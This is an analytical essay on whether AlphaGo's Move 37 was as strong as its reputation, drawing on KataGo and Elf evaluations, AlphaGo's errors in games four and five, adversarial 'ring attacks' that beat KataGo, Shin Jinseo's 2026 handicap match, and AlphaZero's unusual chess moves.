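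AlphaGo didn't need to foresee the rest of the game to choose move 37. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and calls this "incredible foresight". But the value network had learned from the results of millions of other games to sum up a position in a single number. It can rate a stone in that area as helpful without any particular plan for it, much as an experienced player can say that a stone will come in handy without knowing when.

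In the version of AlphaGo that played Lee, search and judgement are hard to separate. Its value network learned from games played by the whole program, which searched before each move, so the network's ratings in Seoul partly reflected those earlier searches. Some of the work behind P10 may therefore have taken place in training, months before the game, and some in the minutes before Huang placed the stone.

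AlphaGo recorded numbers that would help to separate these contributions. For each move in the tree, it kept one total for the value network's estimates and another for the playout results. The 2016 paper shows both averages for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, along with the priors, the share of visits each move received and the continuation the program predicted. The AlphaGo Zero paper has no such breakdown for move 37. DeepMind's later commentaries include the program's assessments during play, but a win-rate estimate gives only the combined result. Finding out what changed AlphaGo's choice would require the value network's first estimate for P10 and a record of how both averages changed as the number of visits grew.

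## Was the move as strong as its reputation?

KataGo is free to download and is much stronger than the program that played Lee, so anyone can now check Move 37. By KataGo's estimates, the move, played at P10, was good, but Black had others about as good, and it did not decide the game.

### How an engine grades a move

An engine grades a move by comparing it with its own first choice, because it has no list of correct moves to check against. It searches the position before the move and records its estimate for the move it would play, then searches the position after the move the player chose. The drop from the first estimate to the second is the move's loss, and a large loss counts as a mistake.

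Most engines give the estimate as a win rate. In the forum thread *Was the ear-reddening move a divine move?*, about a famous move of 1846, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, explained what a win rate of 65% means. The engine searches a few moves ahead, following play it evaluates as good for both sides. Its network rates the resulting positions about as highly as training positions from which the player to move won about 65% of the time. The training games usually come from a slightly older and weaker version of the engine playing itself, with extra randomness in its moves. The figure is therefore not a forecast for games between humans, or even for games the engine plays at its current settings.

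KataGo also estimates the final margin in points. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| Black's move | Win rate | Expected margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the engine's first choice | 52% | 0.3 points ahead | None |
| B | 51% | 0.2 points ahead | 1 percentage point, or 0.1 points on the board |
| C | 40% | 1.2 points behind | 12 percentage points, or 1.5 points on the board |

For practical purposes, B is as good as A, while C is a mistake. But C lowers the win rate so much only because the game is close. A player 20 points ahead could lose the same 1.5 points with almost no change in win rate.

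On this scale, the best possible grade is a loss of zero, because the estimate before a move already assumes that the player will find the best one. A player's win rate rises only when the opponent makes a mistake or the engine had underrated the player's move. So a flat win rate at Move 37 would not count against the move. An engine's estimates can show that a move is exceptional only if the next-best move is much worse.

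A gap of one percentage point can also disappear or reverse when the engine searches longer. Bill Spight, a contributor to the same thread, compared another engine's grades at 100,000 and 200,000 playouts and provisionally trusted the longer search.

### What KataGo makes of P10

The Go analysis site AI Sensei ran the game through KataGo in December 2019. According to its *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made another exchange (a move and the opponent's answer) first and then played "exactly the same move". The two programs thus differed on timing, which can matter because White may no longer give the answer Black wants once there is a stone at P10.

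Wu has since given a fuller assessment. A recent KataGo network gives P10 a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo's imitation network gave it one in ten thousand, but that network was predicting human moves. KataGo's network learned from self-play to predict which moves its own search tends to settle on, so its probability for a move is a first guess at the move's quality. Because that probability is high for P10, KataGo can find the move without a deep search.

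Wu reports that the evaluation doesn't change much at Move 37 or over the next two or three moves, that both players had other options that were about equally good, and that Lee's answer at P11 was fine. Another participant in the discussion, who isn't an expert player, called Move 37 very good but not optimal by the standards of today's engines, and said that KataGo rates Lee's answer as the best one. That view of Move 37 is compatible with AI Sensei's result if the better move was the exchange that KataGo would play first. Different versions of KataGo may also rank nearly equal moves in a different order.

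A match in the summer of 2026 suggests how little such differences matter to humans. Lantz discusses it in *go lives* with Nate Morse, an American Go teacher. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, worth about 18.5 points at the start. He won two games out of three, the last of them by 11.5 points. So even in a game that Morse called "absolutely absurd" for its quality, Shin gave up about seven points. A difference too small to show in KataGo's evaluation would be negligible next to losses of that size.

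### Did it turn the game?

Lee's immediate answer to Move 37 was good. By an engine's evaluation, the move could have turned the game in AlphaGo's favour, as retellings often claim, only if Lee made a mistake afterwards. Any decisive effect must therefore have come later, from the move unsettling him or using up his time.

Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* claims that the psychological balance of the match "changed irrevocably" after move 37. Lee spent a quarter of an hour on his reply, time he needed at the end. But any shock he felt did not stop him from finding a good reply, and a loss of confidence over the next three hours is hard to separate from the effect of losing the day before.

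The timing doesn't fit the move's reputation well either. Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident of winning from about the midpoint. If he meant the midpoint by move count, that was around move 105 of 211, nearly 70 moves after move 37.

There were also larger swings before Move 37. In the forum thread *O Meien on AlphaGo*, Spight reports the grades of Elf, a Go engine from Facebook's researchers, for the opening of the game:

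| Move | What the player did | Loss by Elf's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Black 9 | Approached the lower-left corner before making a solid connection in the lower right | 7 percentage points |
| Black 15 | Threatened to cut White's stones in the lower right | 5 percentage points |
| White 16 | Connected those stones solidly | 10.5 percentage points |

Spight calls the two black moves minor errors and the white one a substantial mistake. These percentages can't be compared directly with KataGo's, because each engine's win rate depends on its own training games. Even so, the largest loss in Elf's analysis of this part of the game comes from a white move that looked completely normal, 21 moves before move 37.

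Professionals watching at the time had trouble finding any mistake by Lee. A member of the forum that hosted *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* reported that around move 150 the commentator Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional, thought Lee had made none, except perhaps in not starting a particular fight at the top. P10 may have received so much of the credit partly because Lee had lost without an obvious blunder and people remembered one very strange move by his opponent.

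Some players picked out other moments. Redmond and Garlock reviewed the game again in a May 2020 video, *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020). One viewer commented that, as they understood it, Lee's first regret after the game was playing E5 instead of F4, in the lower left, far from P10. Two recalled a Korean commentator's remark about D14, on the left side. One of them, who named the commentator as Kim, remembered him saying that if AlphaGo knew D14 worked, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance. These recollections are weak evidence because they date from years after the game.

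### What the stone did for Black

The best argument for P10 is how well it worked with the stones already on the board. Kierulf connected it with moves 15 and 29 and noted that Black eventually had ten points of territory there. O Meien, a professional, looked at the earlier moves in more detail in his 2017 Japanese book about the match. John Fairbairn, a writer on Go, summarises the book in *O Meien on AlphaGo*.

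At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top instead of extending along the bottom. O considered Black's small group in the lower right "heavy", meaning it had too many stones to give up but was not yet safe. By what he called "standard theory", it needed the extension. Move 15 was a peep, a move that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart, and Lee connected them. Players had avoided playing this peep so early because it strengthens White and uses up other possibilities for Black. According to O, the loss was trivial, and Black gained by making White connect solidly before White had a reason to answer differently.

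O and his colleagues first decided that the black group was heavy but not yet open to attack. As the game went on, they came to see the group as a foundation for what followed. They were more impressed by how the surprising moves fitted together than by any one of them. After the first game, O could still attribute AlphaGo's strength to tactics, but this sequence looked like strategy. Go Magic similarly describes P10 as connecting distant parts of the board, supporting several weak groups at once and preparing later attacks.

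Elf's grades complicate this argument. Elf would have answered the peep with a peep at O5, exploiting a weakness in Black's shape. A British 4-dan amateur in the thread says later versions of AlphaGo also rated move 15 as bad if White replied that way. If the programs are right, part of the position that made P10 so effective existed because Lee gave the answer that professionals then considered correct. P10 could still have been an excellent move in that position, but its success doesn't show that the moves leading up to it were good.

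The ten points of territory are weak evidence too. If Black had played P7, the move Redmond expected, it would presumably have gained something in that area as well. The value of P10 is the difference between the two results over the whole board, which can't be measured by counting one area. An engine compares the whole-board results directly, and according to Wu, the difference between P10 and Black's better alternatives is small.

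That is still notable, because P10 seemed to give White so much. In its 2017 post on AlphaGo's innovations, DeepMind describes a similar trade in another game, where AlphaGo made White's stones more solid to improve its own prospects. Players usually avoid such exchanges because they "pay a definite price for uncertain profit". KataGo's evaluation implies that P10's uncertain gains were worth roughly what it gave White.

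Redmond and Garlock's later verdict on P10 was mostly about the surprise. Their book about the AlphaGo games, quoted in the American Go E-Journal's *LIVE TONIGHT* (2020), calls it "the move heard 'round the go world" and adds that "shocking would be an understatement". One viewer of their 2020 review was more impressed by Redmond's account of a fight in the lower left, in which Black's squeeze from the centre made up for a group that White had cut off. The viewer recalled that the Japanese professional Shinji Takao had thought the result clearly favoured White. Strong players were also misjudging Black's central influence elsewhere on the board, so their trouble was not unique to P10.

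### Had nobody played it before?

Fan Hui said he had never seen a human play this move. Humans had played it before, if only the two stones have to match. No one had played it in the same whole-board position, but that is unremarkable because most games between strong players have reached a new position by move 37.

The closest precedent comes from Robert Jasiek's comment on the day of the game. Besides the sixth-line moves, he mentioned that Takemiya would play at the 5-5 point against a stone at 4-4. A 4-4 stone is on the fourth line from two edges, and the 5-5 point is diagonally next to it, towards the centre. Takemiya's move is therefore a shoulder hit on a fourth-line stone, like P10 against Q11, but in a corner instead of along a side. Another forum thread, *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*, links to a game in which the Chinese professional Chang Hao played a fifth-line move, but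 that move may not have been a shoulder hit.

The same thread contains a dispute about a different move, a contact play that AlphaGo favoured against a corner enclosure. Fairbairn objected to treating it as new because a database of professional games held more than 1,000 examples, and Utaro Hashimoto had introduced the move in the 1930s. The British amateur then narrowed the search to positions where that quarter of the board was otherwise empty, as it was when AlphaGo liked to play the move. In the 13,790 games that remained, players had chosen the contact play 57 times, or about once in 240, making it the 14th most popular choice.

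Fairbairn replied that great players such as Hashimoto must have considered the move standard. The amateur checked Hashimoto's games and found 22 suitable positions. Hashimoto had made the contact play in two of them and a more conventional sliding move in eight. In 20 games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the programs chose the contact play in five of seven such positions. AlphaGo routinely played a move that humans had known for decades but rarely chosen.

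A fair search for precedents to P10 would need to look for a similar position, early in the game, with a lone fourth-line stone on the side and few stones nearby. The imitation network gave the move a probability of one in ten thousand, which suggests that examples would be very rare, at least among the internet players it learned from. It is therefore reasonable to call this use of the shape "unseen", although the shape itself had been played before.

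Takemiya had already argued for the idea behind the move in a book on judging positions, whose subtitle Fairbairn translates as "Endeavouring not to surround territory". He wrote that a player should make every stone work efficiently and let territory come by itself. On this view, Black loses nothing by letting White have territory on the fourth line if Black's stones do more elsewhere. Fairbairn points out that few professionals followed Takemiya, though he had been a world champion. Nearly all preferred to take territory, and P10 went against that preference.

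Fairbairn also sees many engine moves foreshadowed in Shinfuseki, the "new opening" movement of the 1930s led by Minoru Kitani and Go Seigen. The scholarly article *Shinfuseki Go's Modern Revolution* disputes the movement's popular reputation for speed, large scale and interest in the centre. It argues that Kitani and Go described their aims in terms of balance and harmony, and that the movement mattered less for particular moves than for the freedom to experiment. That makes Shinfuseki a weaker precedent for P10 than Takemiya, who did give up the sides to build in the centre.

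### How independent is KataGo's opinion?

The assessments in DeepMind's 2016 commentaries can show when AlphaGo began to rate its chances highly, but they can't establish how good P10 was. AlphaGo chose the move based on its own evaluations, and if those overrated P10, its win-rate estimate would be too high as well.

KataGo's evaluation is more reliable because KataGo is stronger and has its own network, trained on its own games. It would not necessarily share an error peculiar to AlphaGo or to the human games AlphaGo started from. But both programs combine neural networks with tree search and learned to evaluate positions from self-play. If that method tends to overrate stones near the centre, KataGo could have the same bias.

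Some evidence suggests that these engines don't simply repeat each other. Elf rejects moves 9 and 15, later versions of AlphaGo no longer favoured move 15, and KataGo would have played Move 37 later. Engines with different training also sometimes agree on a surprising move. In the first game against Lee, AlphaGo's tenth move went against human habits, and *O Meien on AlphaGo* records that Leela Zero, an engine trained purely by self-play, chose the same one. Agreement between engines is stronger evidence when they often disagree, so KataGo's approval of P10 does support the move, though less strongly than a judgement reached by a different method would.

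P10 is also the kind of move that KataGo evaluates most accurately. Morse thought Shin Jinseo read out sequences better than KataGo when the two played a match, but that KataGo was far better at picking the best of several good-looking results. KataGo is known to be weak in large fights and unusual shapes, and P10 didn't start a fight.

No computer can come close to solving Go, so the answer can't be checked that way. A more practical test would have several engines play many games from the position after P10, and as many from the position after P7 or another candidate. If the true difference in win rate were one percentage point, detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 games from each position. Even then, the result would apply only to games between engines, because against a human playing under a time limit, the better move may be the one that is harder to answer.

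## How often are strange machine moves real mistakes?

On 13 March 2016, three days after playing Move 37 in the second game, AlphaGo again played moves that the commentators couldn't explain, but these moves were bad, and AlphaGo lost. A viewer who had learned from Move 37 to trust the program's odd moves would have trusted these too.

### Game four

Lee, playing White, took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, and invaded it at the last minute. This plan made the result depend heavily on one complicated fight. Redmond says in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) that Lee had been trying it since game two without success.

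At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between two black ones at L11. AlphaGo had given the move a probability of about one in ten thousand, the same as Move 37. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 (WGBH, 2016). The program's estimate of its chance of winning was about 70% at that point and did not fall sharply until around move 87.

Several baffling moves followed. According to The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or unusual plans that would eventually work, as others had that week. Once AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had collapsed, its way of choosing moves made things worse, because it treated a loss by half a point the same as a loss by fifty. When every move seems to lose, such a program may pick moves that work only if the opponent overlooks something obvious.

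On the day of the game, Redmond told Google that move 78 was "really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win. By the next day, after going through the variations, he was convinced that it didn't work. Black could have answered at L10, threatening to capture the new stone from below, and a strong amateur could have found this with some thought. Later engine analysis supported Redmond's conclusion. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo still has Black comfortably ahead after move 78.

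AlphaGo's imitation network gave about the same probability to a sound move and to one that should have failed. In both games, the player who made the move won.

DeepMind did not immediately know what had gone wrong. Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo's research, told the University of Toronto that it was hard to tell which weakness had caused the loss. The low probability of move 78 only partly explains the loss. It may have kept AlphaGo from analyzing the move in advance, but the program still had time to search for a reply once the stone was on the board.

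In a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016, Aja Huang suggested two possible causes. The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. Huang's slide, which wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* includes in another member's copy, has a question mark after each cause. He also said that the latest version found the correct reply, apparently after much more training.

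An early version of Leela Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, gave the same wrong reply to move 78, so the fault did not come only from AlphaGo's human examples. Yet Black still won when Leela Zero played both sides from there, so the wrong reply alone did not necessarily lose the game. After Huang's talk, someone asked how many more weaknesses of this kind AlphaGo had, which nobody could have determined from the one Lee had found.

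### Game five

Two days later, AlphaGo played White and lost a group of stones early. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls this a clear mistake, but quotes Redmond's estimate that it lost AlphaGo only about five points. Wired called it a rookie error. Fortune (2016) reported that Hassabis tweeted about AlphaGo's comeback from an "initial big mistake". However, Google's post under his name said the move could have been creative and effective.

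DeepMind's own commentary lets us choose between these descriptions. In *Game 5*, Fan Hui traces the trouble to move 58, ten moves after the one Redmond had criticised. AlphaGo's white stones were then close to escaping from Black, which would have decided the game immediately. Many live commentators had already found a continuation that caused Black serious problems. AlphaGo instead played move 58, Lee answered with move 59, and AlphaGo's group died.

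Fan Hui looked up the program's data and found that its win-rate estimate had barely changed. The estimate was 56% at move 26 and above 70% by move 68. He concluded that AlphaGo was not confused the way it had been in game four. He wrote that a human looking for the best move would call the exchange foolish, but that White was by no means behind on the whole board.

The flat estimate shows that AlphaGo did not suddenly judge that it was losing, but the exchange may still have been a mistake. If the program had missed the winning continuation, its estimate before move 58 would not have included that win, so throwing it away would not have changed the estimate. In game four, the estimate stayed high for about eight moves after a real blunder.

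The dead stones still had some value. AlphaGo's next move, move 60, made a large profit along the bottom. Black could have refuted it earlier, but now the refutation would have brought the dead stones back to life. Fan Hui thinks this "may have been" the compensation AlphaGo was looking for. He also accepts that the program may have missed a chance to finish the game.

The exchange is best read as a small mistake. AlphaGo had a stronger continuation, so "creative" is too kind. The critics were right about the fight but overstated how much AlphaGo lost.

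The mistake may have helped AlphaGo. Fan Hui writes that Lee looked as if he had gone "from hell to paradise". Twenty moves later, Lee avoided a fight in the centre that he would normally have taken on. Fan Hui mainly blames the sense of superiority Lee felt after his unexpected gains. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose to 76%.

### Working out the rate

AlphaGo's strange moves against Lee included at least one good move and several mistakes. To find out how often such a move is a mistake, one would have to count how many of the engine's moves look wrong to experts and how many of those really are wrong, which people seldom do.

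As an invented example, suppose an engine plays 1,000 moves and 5 of them are errors. Experts think 20 of the moves look wrong, including all 5 errors. The engine errs on only 0.5% of its moves, but 25% of the moves that look wrong to experts are errors.

The experts' doubt is therefore very informative, because an error is fifty times as likely when they doubt a move, even though the engine hardly ever errs. But they are still mistaken about 15 of every 20 moves they doubt, so their objection alone doesn't show that the engine has blundered.

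The 25% depends on the experts as well as the engine. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Strange-looking moves that are errors |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20, or 25% |
| The engine makes only one error, which looks wrong | 1 of 16, or 6% |
| Only two of the five errors look wrong to the experts | 2 of 17, or 12% |
| The experts have learned to accept 10 of the 15 good moves | 5 of 10, or 50% |

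As people become familiar with an engine's style, fewer of its good moves surprise them, so the moves that still look wrong are more likely to be errors. If a professional who has studied engines for ten years thinks a move is a mistake, that is better evidence of an error than the same reaction was in March 2016.

Move 37 is a single example from the strange moves that turned out well, so it can't be used to estimate how often strange moves are mistakes. It shows that at least one strange move was good, but that would almost certainly be true even if most were errors. If each of 20 strange moves independently had a 75% chance of being an error, the chance that at least one was good would be 99.7%. If the chance of error were 90%, the chance of at least one good move would still be 88%.

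Adding more famous examples doesn't help us estimate how often strange machine moves are mistakes, because people choose those examples for having turned out well. People explain and name a strange move that wins a game, but one that loses usually gets only a line in the match report, unless the opponent is as famous as Lee Sedol.

Even a complete count of the Lee match would give only a rough error rate, because AlphaGo played only about 500 moves in the five games. If experts had marked ten of them as strange and three had proved to be errors, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 7% to 65%. The result would also depend on how many points a move must lose to count as an error. If Redmond's estimate is right, AlphaGo's exchange in game five would count with a threshold of three points but not with one of ten.

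### An opponent that looks for mistakes

An engine's error rate also depends on its opponent. In ordinary games, both players try to reach positions that are good for themselves, and an engine that learned from self-play has trained on many such positions. An opponent can instead try to reach positions that the engine misjudges.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo stronger than any human. They report that the same adversary loses even to amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by playing Go well.

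The researchers adapted the self-play method used by AlphaZero. Their adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play well in general. When searching ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not see or change the numbers inside KataGo's network, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

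In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) trained their adversary against progressively harder versions of KataGo. The adversary first faced older, weaker versions, then newer ones, then versions that searched more positions before each move. After 200 million training steps, it won more than 95% of its games against KataGo with no search. It needed another 300 million steps to reliably beat a version that searched.

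The first weakness the adversary found was a scoring technicality. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few hopeless stones across KataGo's much larger areas, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, but the computer rules left them on the board, and an area that touched stones of both colours counted for neither player. KataGo therefore lost a game that human players would have scored as a win for it. Some Go players objected that this was not a real defeat, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and continued training the adversary.

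The adversary then found a weakness that works under human rules as well:

1. It places a group of stones where KataGo will surround them. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. It gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but plays elsewhere, because it rates the ring as almost indestructible.
3. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate usually falls only when it is too late to save the stones.

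With more search, KataGo was harder to beat but still vulnerable. Gleave and colleagues report the following results for the ring attack, in which the adversary used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's search per move | Approximate strength | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | Top European professional | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Superhuman | 96% |
| 10 million visits | Far beyond any human | 72% |

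Amateurs can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and repeatedly beat superhuman versions of KataGo and Leela Zero with no computer help. Other players used the method against the engines Sai and Fine Art. The adversary itself, with no further training, won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against Elf. The best humans would struggle to win 1% of their games against either engine.

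The weakness probably arose because large rings under attack were so rare in KataGo's games against itself that its network got little training in judging them. Other engines were trained in much the same way, so they tended to have the same weakness.

KataGo makes a real mistake during a ring attack when it keeps playing elsewhere while a huge group is dying. These moves look strange to a strong human, but someone who had drawn the usual lesson from Move 37 would suspect a deep plan, especially because KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays high almost to the end.

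Rings of this kind hardly ever appear unless someone sets out to create them, so the attack doesn't mean that KataGo errs in most of its games. In the invented example, an opponent who forced 25 more such errors in 1,000 moves would raise the error rate from 0.5% to 3% without any change to the engine. If all 25 looked wrong to the experts, 30 of the 45 strange moves, or two in three, would be errors.

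### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By December 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat the latest network. But *Beyond the Board*, a post from FAR AI, which did much of this research, reports that a newly trained adversary could beat it with a similar attack.

The researchers also found a different weakness in that network, called the gift attack in *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo, for no apparent reason, lets it capture two stones. The training on rings had not protected the network against this attack, because it involves no ring.

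In a second defence, the researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, retrained KataGo against that adversary, and repeated this for several rounds. *Iterated adversarial training* describes the attack that beat the retrained KataGo. The adversary first gets KataGo to build bamboo joints, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. Bamboo joints are normally efficient and hard to cut, but here they become part of another vulnerable ring.

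| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained over several rounds | Ring attack with bamboo joints | 512 | 81% |
| Retrained over several rounds | Ring attack with bamboo joints | 4,096 | 4% |

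The last row is the most encouraging result for the defence. With a moderate amount of search, the retrained engine nearly always survived that attack. With only 512 visits it usually lost, so its network still misjudged the positions and more search made up for the errors.

The researchers also tried changing the kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and no single small area reveals a ring. They therefore trained a new engine with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This engine was still vulnerable to the ring attack, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, so the kind of network was evidently not the main cause.

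KataGo has continued to train on such positions. Nate Morse, the American Go teacher, told Lantz in August 2026 that the most obvious attacks no longer work. He believes many others exist, and that people found the ring first partly because it is easy for humans to understand. A weakness that humans could not describe or remember would be harder to find by watching games, though a trained adversary might still exploit it.

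### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

A month before that interview, Shin Jinseo played KataGo in Seoul without using any such trick. He lost the first game on 17 July 2026 and won the next two, on 19 and 21 July. Morse thinks Shin could have tried to exploit a known weakness, but that doing so would have defeated the purpose of the match.

KataGo's first move, the third stone on the board, was an unusually distant approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin said afterwards that it had wiped out everything he had prepared and that he had even wanted to ask to restart the game, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He most regretted that the move had affected his state of mind.

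According to Morse, Shin thought it meant that KataGo was playing to exploit him rather than simply choosing the best moves. So he defended too much early on and later felt forced to attack. At move 90, he made a slightly inaccurate push. KataGo took advantage of it immediately, and Shin then had to try to kill a white group in the centre, but failed.

Morse considers the strange first move extremely rare for KataGo without its setting for handicap games, which favours complicated moves on the assumption that the opponent can't search as deeply. The organisers had not switched that setting on, though Morse at first thought they had. The small amount of randomness in KataGo's search could in theory have produced the move, but he finds that very unlikely.

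KataGo's win doesn't show that the move was good. Shin made no real mistake in the opening, according to the newspaper, and his lead shrank only gradually. The move's clearest effect was to upset Shin, and a poor move he had never seen before might have upset him just as much.

The handicap also makes the match an unusual test. Shin played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, while KataGo received half a point in compensation instead of the usual 7.5. Estimates of the handicap's value range from about 17 to 18.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin began the third game with an estimated 99% chance of winning.

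Shin won the second game by only 4.5 points, so KataGo had gained about 14 points on him, twice as many as in the third game. If both had played the same moves without the head start, Shin would have lost both games.

They would not have played the same way, though. Shin deliberately gave up points to keep the position simple, which he could do safely only because he was ahead. KataGo was not at full strength, because it had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus overtime. The result shows that under these conditions the gap between them was smaller than most people had expected. In practice games, Shin had won with a three-stone handicap but never with two.

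The handicap also makes KataGo's odd moves harder to grade. KataGo began with so little chance of winning that a mistake could hardly lower its win rate, so the expected margin in points is more informative. But a player far behind may be right to choose a move that loses a few more points against the best reply, if the move is hard enough to answer.

During a late fight in the second game, KataGo played different moves from the ones it chose when people ran it at home with longer searches. Morse hesitated to call the original moves mistakes because KataGo was losing throughout. He said only that they may have made a win slightly less likely.

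### Fights and quiet positions

That fight was unusual because Shin survived it. Strong players normally avoid fighting engines. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains one reason in its coverage of the second game. When an engine starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone, the opponent is almost certain that it has an answer ready, which affects the opponent's confidence and plans.

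It is usually sensible to assume that an engine that leaves a group alone has an answer to an attack on it, but the ring attack works because KataGo can do this without having one. A single overlooked move can decide the game in a fight, whereas in quieter positions an engine can be slightly wrong about many moves and still judge the overall position nearly correctly.

Like Morse, KataGo's developer David Wu thinks that engines surpass humans mainly in judgement, not calculation. He believes engines still calculate better than humans on average, but that professionals can occasionally beat them in a sharp sequence. He knows of no human who has outplayed the best engines by slowly gaining ground through better judgement.

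The cases here fit that pattern. AlphaGo made its errors in games four and five during fights, and KataGo also errs in fights when it loses a ring of stones. Move 37 didn't start a fight. Experts in 2016 found both AlphaGo's errors and move 37 strange, but they had better reason to distrust the moves played in fights.

In the invented example, suppose that 12 of the 20 strange-looking moves came in quiet positions and one of them was an error, while the other 8 came in fights and 4 of them were errors. The overall error rate would still be 25%, but it would be about 8% for strange moves in quiet positions and 50% for those in fights.

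## Did AlphaZero itself play moves that looked wrong?

AlphaZero played chess moves that puzzled grandmasters, and its main opponent, the engine Stockfish, seems to have misevaluated others. These moves are harder to assess than Move 37 because no live audience watched the games and DeepMind chose which games to publish.

### Learning from its own search

AlphaZero has one neural network that supplies both the priors and the value of a position, jobs that AlphaGo gave to separate networks. The network starts with random numbers, so the program's first games are close to random. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues describe a training loop:

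1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of its tree search, then picks a move at random, favouring those the search visited most.
2. For every position in the game, it records the final result and the share of visits each move received.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its value for a position moves towards the result, and its priors move towards the visit shares.
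4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

For a single position, training tries to reduce the quantity

**(z − v)² − Σ π log p**

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's value estimate, π is a move's share of the visits and p is its prior. The sum runs over all legal moves. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second shrinks as it gets better at predicting how its own search divides the visits.

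Suppose the network gives a move a prior of 2%, but the search rates the resulting positions highly and makes 320 of its 800 visits there. Training then raises the prior from 2% towards 40%. In similar positions later, the search treats the move as a leading candidate from the start and examines it more thoroughly. If this closer examination exposes a flaw, the move's share of visits falls, and so does its prior. During training, the program also adds random noise to the priors in the current position, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect.

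To play Move 37, AlphaGo had to override a prior learned from human games. AlphaZero has no such prior, so a move no human would consider can be its first choice even before it searches. Anyone who calls an AlphaZero move surprising has to name the person or engine it surprised.

AlphaZero learned without human games, but the researchers still supplied the rules, designed the search and matched the network's layout to the board.

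### The queen in the corner

In December 2017, Demis Hassabis told an AI conference that AlphaZero played in "a third, almost alien, way", like neither a human nor a program. According to MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero’s “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*, one of his examples was a game in which it moved its queen to the corner of the board. "It's like chess from another dimension," he said. The move was almost certainly 26 Qh1, which AlphaZero played as White in one of that year's games against Stockfish. The square h1 is the corner on White's right.

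The queen, the strongest piece, moves any distance along a row, column or diagonal. On an empty board it can reach 27 squares from the centre but only 21 from a corner such as h1. In this game it had even less room on h1, because White's own king and bishop blocked two of its three lines. AlphaZero was also a knight and a pawn behind. A player that far behind usually needs an attack and would normally want the queen near the enemy king. The English grandmaster Keene (2018), in *Frankenchess*, called h1 "possibly the worst square on the board".

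A black pawn was attacking the queen, so it had to move, but the corner was an odd place to put it. Keene explains that the move prepared an exchange of bishops. AlphaZero's bishop stood diagonally in front of the queen, and on the next move it advanced along that diagonal to the centre, with the queen protecting it from behind. The exchange drew Black's last pawn off the column at the edge of the board, which was the queen's other line from the corner. AlphaZero then lined up its queen and a rook on that column, next to Black's king. By move 39 a series of captures had won it a rook, and it won the game in 56 moves.

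Nobody seems to have taken 26 Qh1 for a mistake when it was played. Keene already knew the result when he wrote about the square, so he was expressing astonishment, not making a judgement that later proved wrong. Stockfish may have misjudged the position, but ChessBase (2017) noted that DeepMind published only ten games, all AlphaZero wins, and left out the evaluations.

Keene doesn't cite an engine evaluation of 26 Qh1 either, and AlphaZero's win alone doesn't show that the corner was the best square for the queen. Silver and colleagues printed the whole game, so anyone could compare the move with the alternatives using a current version of Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's method.

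### Four pawns for a position

In the second example, the contrary evaluation came from a chess engine, Stockfish. Silver told MIT Technology Review in 2019 about a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and tried to give up a fifth. Chess players commonly count a pawn as 1 point and a knight or bishop as 3, so four pawns are worth more than a knight, and losing that much material decides most games between strong players. Silver said Stockfish rated its own position as "winning fantastically", while AlphaZero also rated its position favourably.

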